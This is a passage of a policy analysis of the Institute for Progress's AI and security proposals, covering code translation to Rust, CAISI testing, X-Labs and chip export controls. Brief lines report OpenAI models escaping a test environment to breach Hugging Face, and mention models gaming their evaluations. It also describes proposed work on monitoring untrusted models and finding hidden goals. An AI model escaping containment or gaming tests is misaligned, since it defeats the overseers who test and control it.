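They estimate that the project would save about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability causes $4.8 million in damage, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Preventing one would then save $27,000 on average ($24,000 in expected damage plus the cost of the fix), so the total implies about 74,000 memory flaws in the 100 million lines. If attackers exploited only 0.05 percent, the savings would fall to about $400 million. That is still four times the project's cost, so it looks like good value even then, provided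 that people install the new versions.

Bradley and Sastry admit that translated code may not get installed, since operators of critical infrastructure often keep old software for fear of breaking something. They also expect attackers to move to other methods, such as tricking employees. Log4j, their own example of a neglected library, shows that attackers can also exploit flaws other than memory errors. It was written in Java, and they concede in a note that its 2021 flaw was not a memory error. They also cite Android, where memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent of vulnerabilities in six years. But Google achieved that mainly by writing new code in safer languages, so it is weak evidence for translating old code.

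The other serious doubt is whether a translation behaves like the original. When researchers used a mostly automatic system to translate six interpreter programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines from C to Rust, all six translations passed every test the system had been given. They passed only 62 to 92 percent of the tests withheld from the system. A library that passes its own tests could still break the programs that depend on it.

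By January 2026 Bradley had grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a nonprofit for the project. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a small-scale trial of the method, in which engineers used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. They checked the result with differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to both versions and looks for differences. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version was as fast as the old one, but AI translations still need human oversight. The trial supports the technical idea. It slightly weakens the economic one because a large company did pay to fix a shared library, though Google has less reason to fix libraries it doesn't use.

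### The 2026 call for proposals

The Great Refactor was one of 16 original Launch Sequence proposals, seven of which concerned security. Besides those already described, Miles Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* would give defenders advanced AI to find and fix software flaws. Simon Grimm wants to detect new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, a method called metagenomics. Patrick Shafto's *The Infinity Project* would use AI and mathematics to verify critical processes.

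In January 2026 IFP turned the collection into a rolling program. Anyone can submit a pitch of 200 to 400 words. IFP helps the best authors develop a full plan over 8 to 14 weeks, pays them $10,000 on publication, introduces them to philanthropic funders, and helps recruit someone to lead the project. It claims no ownership of the ideas or any resulting company. The first collection was written mainly for the US government, but IFP now also welcomes projects that need only philanthropic money.

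The call also covers more kinds of safety work than the original security projects, most of which protect people or infrastructure from attackers. The new list has a category for alignment and control, with ideas such as AI agents that look for hidden goals in another model or monitor an untrusted model while it works. The call also suggests a clearinghouse for weak signs of bioterrorism. DNA suppliers, equipment sellers and AI companies would report suspicious behavior to a nonprofit, which could notice patterns that no single company would see.

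Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, is one of the five advisers who help vet proposals. His role is consistent with IFP's refusal of corporate donations, but it gives someone from a frontier developer a say in which safety projects reach funders. The risk of a conflict of interest is probably small for a project like The Great Refactor, but it would be larger for one that tests OpenAI's models or recommends limits on them.

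Judging by IFP's own list of results, the science proposals have had more success with the federal government than the security ones. By January 2026, one science proposal had inspired an NSF program and a bipartisan bill, and supporters were drafting another bill based on a proposal for checking published studies. The security authors mostly continued their projects at nonprofits, though Shafto was building mathematical tools at DARPA.

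### Watney's X-Labs proposal

The NSF program is based on a proposal by Watney. In IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, he argues that the usual federal research grant is badly suited to AI projects. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health funds one lead researcher's project at around $600,000 a year for three to five years, which isn't enough to train a large scientific model or keep a permanent team of engineers.

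Watney would fund 25 independent laboratories at $10–50 million a year each for seven years, and renew no more than 70 percent of them. Some would do open-ended basic science, some would each build one missing tool or dataset, and others would fund people with early ideas. New teams could get $1–3 million to plan a laboratory. Agencies could start without a new law by using "other transactions," flexible agreements that avoid many of the rules on grants and contracts. In an earlier version of the plan, *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, Watney proposed 20 laboratories by 2026, funded from existing agency budgets.

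The essay is about scientific output. Watney mentions software security, pathogen detection and chip verification as work such laboratories could do, but he doesn't discuss misaligned models or ask for a laboratory to study them. His funding model could still serve safety research. His second type of award would support the kind of organization that Bradley and Sastry want for The Great Refactor.

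NSF announced a similar program, then called Tech Labs, in December 2025. In *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025), Watney praised the size and flexibility of the awards but also wanted the model to fund more "blue sky, basic research." He warned that agencies would have to bet on the right team and supervise it without getting in its way, and said a true experiment needs some way to fail.

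In May 2026 NSF adopted the name X-Labs and committed $1.5 billion over ten years. It said think tanks had informed the design but didn't name any, though the shared name makes IFP's claim of influence believable. The program is smaller than Watney's, averaging $150 million a year, while his 25 laboratories would cost at least $250 million. It also pays teams for reaching milestones toward usable technology, which is closer to his tool-building laboratories than to his basic science ones. None of its five topics is about AI safety. The first two were scientific instruments and quantum systems, and in September NSF added AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics."

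The web profile that credits Watney with testimony to Congress is weak evidence, because such testimony would leave an official record. Tim Fist testified for IFP at the April 2025 hearing on DeepSeek held by the House science committee's research subcommittee (Fist 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*).

### From AISI to CAISI

The government needs people who can use the better tests that research produces. In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) asked the Trump administration to build on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST. AISI already had a strong technical team, and NIST could hire flexibly, paid well by government standards, and had the industry's trust. But NIST's mission is not national security, and IFP expected AISI to drift toward writing general guidelines unless the White House asked for something else.

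IFP wanted the commerce secretary or the National Security Council to give AISI three tasks. AISI would assess American and foreign models, using unreleased weights and research findings where it could get them. It would predict the models' implications for national security and report to the responsible officials. It would also advise on policy, for example by setting the technical limits in export controls.

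The administration took a similar approach. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign systems. A month later the AI Action Plan gave CAISI a leading role in testing frontier models for national security risks and told it to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. The plan also called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from CAISI and NSF. The program is close to the research effort IFP requested, though the plan did not promise to match the scale of the Human Genome Project.

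Funding has been harder to get than a mandate. Congress set aside up to $10 million for AISI in its 2024 budget. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) also reported that Representative Jay Obernolte thought CAISI needed close to $100 million a year. That is about ten times AISI's 2024 allocation, and about as much as IFP thought all technical safety research received in 2025.

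GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) reports that at a House hearing in January 2026, several lawmakers also worried that the administration's budget request would leave agencies without enough money to carry out the rest of the plan, and Democrats asked about the effect of staff turnover. The House science committee has since approved a bill to authorize CAISI, as its chairman noted in *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*, though authorization does not itself provide funding.

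### Is voluntary access enough?

An executive order of June 2026 provided for voluntary government reviews of AI models. The lack of a requirement makes no difference for many Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights and CAISI can download them, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. It matters most for unreleased American models, which officials can examine only if the developer cooperates.

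There is a good argument for keeping government testing voluntary. Companies will probably share more with testers who can't punish them, and IFP listed the industry's trust among NIST's advantages. A company may also want the help, since CAISI can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that no developer has. Voluntary agreements can start quickly, while a compulsory system would need Congress to pass a law.

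IFP's own account of the AI race weakens the case for voluntary testing. If competition stops companies from paying for adequate security, it will also tempt them to shorten a review that delays a release. The temptation is strongest for a company whose model looks risky, because it has the most to lose from a bad result. If even one company stays out, the government could be left unaware of the most dangerous model.

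A review just before release also comes too late for a model that its developer has used internally for months. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so the danger began before any outside customer was involved. IFP was right to ask for information about unreleased models, but its 2025 submission proposed no way for officials to require it.

A review also has little effect unless somebody acts on the result. The government restricted the release of Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities, so it has some power even without compulsory testing. A modest improvement would be to require developers above a certain size to notify CAISI of new frontier models and let it test them, without making release depend on approval. This would close the most important gap, which is that testing is voluntary, and would fall well short of the licensing IFP criticizes.

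### What a national security mission leaves out

A narrow mission helped AISI survive a change of government and gives a small staff clear priorities. It also leaves out many ordinary harms, such as unreliable medical advice, discrimination in hiring and chatbots that harm children. Other agencies have some authority over these, but few have CAISI's technical skill.

The mission fits less well with misalignment, which is supposed to be one of IFP's main concerns. IFP's 2025 request is about capabilities, or what a model can do, and gives cyber, biological and chemical weapons as examples. In its January 2026 call for proposals, IFP asks for ways to measure both "capabilities and propensities," or what a model tends to do. A test can show that a model can break into a company's network without showing whether it would do so unasked.

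A model's capabilities are easier to test than its tendencies, because a model either completes an attack or it doesn't. A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test, and IFP wants new defenses against models that game their evaluations. CAISI could do this work under its existing mission, since a model that attacks American companies on its own is a national security problem. But the officials who set CAISI's priorities would have to request the work, and IFP didn't include it in its 2025 list of tasks.

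## Which rules for AI companies and chips IFP supports and rejects

Most of IFP's requests to Washington are for money, faster permits or voluntary testing, but it has also taken positions on rules that companies would have to obey. It opposes broad licensing of models and is wary of a pause, but it supports legal limits on the sale of AI chips and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Watney did not sign any of the documents that set out these positions.

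### Licensing and pauses

In *Preparing for Launch*, the Institute for Progress sides with critics who call licensing above a computation threshold "brittle." Fist, Burga and Hwang don't explain the word, but as training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold misses more and more dangerous models while still burdening large harmless ones.

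They complain that many proposals for reducing AI risk neglect the harm done by stalled progress, and in a footnote they cite the calls for a temporary pause after GPT-4 as an example. They don't estimate how much harm that pause would have done. Their main example of stalled progress is the lack of vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, but those vaccines are underfunded, so a pause in training larger models might not delay them much.

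Fist, Burga and Hwang write that misuse and misalignment "could well cause real harm in the near future," but they object to these two remedies.

Two proposals have since entered the debate over slowing down. In September 2026, after a series of alarming incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" (Hendrix, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, 2026). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Watney once worked at R Street, but he may not share its view. We can't infer IFP's view of either proposal from its footnote, which is a year older and concerns a different proposal.

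### Screening DNA orders

Fist, Burga and Hwang are more willing to accept restrictions in biology, where they want the government to ensure that DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. A good reason to make screening compulsory is that an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

The proposal is a single sentence that names no agency, penalty or list of dangerous sequences. It doesn't cover laboratory machines that make DNA on site. The duty would fall entirely on the DNA companies, not on AI developers.

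### How conditional export controls would work

IFP has written its most detailed rules about chips. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it called access to AI chips America's largest advantage over China in AI. But it acknowledged that the existing export bans weaken American firms in the restricted markets, make room for foreign competitors, and give buyers a reason to design American parts out of their products. It added that the bans do nothing about chips that have already been smuggled.

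IFP's remedy was conditional export controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, discovers a problem such as large-scale smuggling, it usually tightens the limits across the board. Under IFP's proposal, it would still tighten them but exempt chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse. A chipmaker could then keep selling in a market by making its chips more secure. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a similar plan in which BIS and other agencies would certify the secure chips, and no existing control would be loosened.

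IFP's example came from the rules of early 2025, which let a company in most countries import up to 1,700 chips like the Nvidia H100 each year without a license. The rules set no limit on such imports for a country as a whole. A smuggler could therefore set up 60 shell companies, which exist only on paper, and order 1,700 chips for each. Those 102,000 chips would roughly fill one of the largest data centers then under construction. IFP wrote that large-scale smugglers already worked this way.

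IFP proposed a much lower limit on how many chips each company could buy in suspected smuggling centers, and named Malaysia and Singapore as countries under suspicion. Companies there could still buy up to 1,700 chips if the chips had safeguards such as location checks. IFP didn't give a figure for the lower limit, but if it were 100, 60 companies could buy only 6,000 chips without safeguards in total. A location check can time how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server, because a chip in Shenzhen can't respond to a server in Singapore as quickly as a nearby chip can.

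IFP hoped that later exemptions would reward more ambitious features, such as a meter that detects forbidden uses without revealing the user's data, or a set of chips whose slow outside connections would make it hard to combine with others into a large training cluster. Another was offline licensing, in which a chip needs authorization to keep working. IFP also insisted that these features contain no "kill switches," because those would erode trust in American technology. That is hard to reconcile with offline licensing, since a chip that stops working when its authorization runs out has something very like a kill switch, and foreign buyers would probably see it that way.

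The rule behind the shell company example didn't last. In May 2025, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* noted that the Trump administration was working on a replacement. That same month, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips. The bill is stricter than IFP's proposal, which offered the checks as a way to earn a higher limit.

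All of these rules would need staff to enforce them. IFP wrote that a single shipment of smuggled chips was worth almost twice BIS's export enforcement budget. BIS had asked Congress for another $32 million for 2025, about a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter. IFP also suggested charging fees for some licenses, using penalties to reward whistleblowers, and letting private citizens sue violators for a share of the money.

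### The memory bandwidth limit

In the same submission, IFP asked BIS to restrict a kind of chip that the controls did not cover. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within the American limits. It was worse than the H100 for the initial training of a model but 20 percent faster at running a finished one because of its memory. IFP thought this speed mattered more than before because new models use a lot of computation when reasoning about an answer, and developers train new models partly on the output of old ones.

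IFP proposed a limit of 2 terabytes per second on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The limit would have applied to data center chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory. The H20, at 4.0 terabytes per second, was well over it, as was the H100, at 3.35, which the United States already kept from China. IFP put the best Chinese chip at 1.6, so the limit would have blocked only chips better than China's own.

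That comparison soon went out of date. In the Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Saif Khan, Burga, Fist and Georgia Adamson wrote that Nvidia's H200 has only 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. The H200 moves about 4.8 terabytes per second, which implies about 3.2 for the 910C. The argument for a limit as low as 2 terabytes per second therefore has to depend on how few chips China can make.

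### Chip policy since 2025

By October 2025 the H20 needed an export license, and the US government had approved exports only in limited quantities. This was close to what IFP had wanted, but the debate had moved on to better chips. Nvidia was lobbying to sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price.

In Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Adamson, Khan, Burga and Fist argued that halving the chip would achieve little, because a Chinese company could simply buy twice as many. They estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one of B300s. They then compared how much AI computing power the two countries would acquire in 2026:

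| Scenario for 2026 | Computing power acquired |
|---|---|
| No chip exports to China, no smuggling | US gets 31 times as much as China |
| No exports, but China smuggles in 4 percent of US chips | US gets 11 to 12 times as much |
| Nvidia sells B30As to China at its pre-2022 share of sales | US gets about 4 times as much |
| All US chipmakers sell comparable chips aggressively | China gets 1.1 times as much as the US |

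The first figure is based on expected American output equal to 6.89 million B300s, with three quarters going to US customers, and Chinese output equal to 167,000. Chinese output is so small that smuggling 4 percent of American output into China would cut the US lead by almost two thirds. On these figures, enforcement matters nearly as much as the ban itself, which supports IFP's request for a larger BIS budget.

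In *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*, Freifeld reports that Fist told Reuters meaningful sales would be "functionally ending the export control regime that we have today." President Trump decided against selling the Blackwell chips in November 2025. The administration then considered selling the H200, the best chip of the previous generation. Khan and his co-authors estimated that unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American advantage from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. Shortly after they published, the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow the sales.

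The effect of this depended on how many chips China bought. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited an IFP estimate that China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year without export restrictions. But the Council on Foreign Relations noted early reports that China might refuse the offer, as it had refused the H20.

Policy became stricter again in 2026. A House committee advanced several export control bills in April, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at foreign data centers that let Chinese companies use American chips. Data centers must check who owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Exporters also need new licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,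 Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusual risk of smuggling. Two of these are the countries IFP named in 2025, but no evidence connects IFP to the rule. The policy may not be stable. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group considers a middle path between making deals with China and strict enforcement the most likely outcome.

IFP's advice changed less than the policy did, though its emphasis shifted. In March 2025, IFP wanted to ease the burden of chip controls by exempting secure chips. By the end of the year, its staff were mostly arguing against selling advanced chips to China at all. The two positions are compatible because the exemptions were for firms in third countries. Adamson and her co-authors also wanted to bar China from buying any of the lithography machines it needs to make advanced chips. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues still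 listed tighter chip controls as a way to extend America's lead.

### State laws and the two federal bills

IFP has no known public position on the main American proposals for regulating frontier developers, and there are no known statements on them by Watney or his co-founder Alec Stapp. The proposals are California's SB 1047 and SB 53, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act in Congress, and preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The lack of known statements isn't evidence that IFP or its founders support or oppose any of them.

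SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Critics feared it would damage open models, but its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that amendments had addressed their concerns (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency. The US Senate meanwhile voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The White House kept pressing for uniform federal rules, first in a December 2025 order and then in a March 2026 list of proposals for Congress (CSET, *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*).

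Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out its main rules:

- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including how they protect model weights and decide when to use a model internally.
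- They would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.
- CAISI would license independent auditors, and large developers would have to hire one.
- Congress would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI.

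The draft would license auditors, so it differs from the model licensing that IFP has criticized. Some smaller provisions, such as prizes for interpretability research and grants to people who maintain critical open source software, resemble IFP's proposals. IFP could still oppose the bill as a whole.

Preemption was the most disputed part of the bill. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, praised the single federal standard (*The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, 2026). More than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organizations asked Congress to reject the bill (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

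The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It keeps the public safety plans and independent audits and adjusts the duties to the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Incident reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," as quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise that includes nothing from IFP. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

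### The objection from the safety camp

A developer can turn down research grants, prizes and faster permits. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, insists that government must keep the authority to act when private oversight fails. The paper is about auditors and doesn't mention IFP, but its point applies even more strongly to IFP's program. IFP's chip controls bind chip sellers and DNA screening would bind DNA companies, but neither rule stops an American developer from training or releasing a dangerous model. IFP would also attach security duties to federal help, but these would apply only to companies that want the help.

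IFP hasn't responded to ARI directly, but the reasons Fist, Burga and Hwang give for caution apply here: AI's capabilities are hard to predict, dangerous capabilities will spread beyond the companies a regulator can watch, and central control is also dangerous.

These are good reasons to oppose a licensing system, but much weaker ones against audits or compulsory incident reports, which give officials no control over a model's release. IFP's own plan seems to need such reports, because it relies on early warnings from inside the leading laboratories. The safety camp is right that a company that fears bad publicity may withhold a warning unless the law requires it to report.

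### The objection from chip sellers

Chip sellers have the opposite complaint. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and a common argument for allowing it is that Huawei will otherwise win those customers, use the revenue to grow and compete with American firms around the world. Many accelerationists agree. Charles Wessner, who isn't a chip seller, makes a broader case about the drawbacks of export controls in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026). He argues that they can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. IFP largely agrees with him, since *Preparing for Launch* also treats controls as a way to buy time.

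IFP's staff answer the point about Huawei in their two chip papers. They estimate that Huawei's 2025 output equaled only 1 to 4 percent of American production, too little to replace Nvidia even in China, so American chips sold there would add to China's total instead of displacing Chinese chips. They argue that Beijing would also keep steering buyers toward Huawei whatever Washington did, and had already told companies not to buy some of Nvidia's weaker chips. If factories are short of capacity, making chips for China also leaves fewer for American customers.

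This is convincing for the next year or two but less so over a decade, because the estimates depend on China remaining unable to make advanced chips in quantity. IFP itself warned in March 2025 that bans push supply chains away from American technology in the long term. Its staff's solution is to restrict chipmaking machines as well, which would work only if allied countries that make these machines did the same.

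Chip companies also dislike location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer found vendors openly selling banned H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Conditional controls are IFP's best offer to these companies because they let a firm with secure chips sell more abroad, but a company that denies there is any smuggling has little reason to accept.
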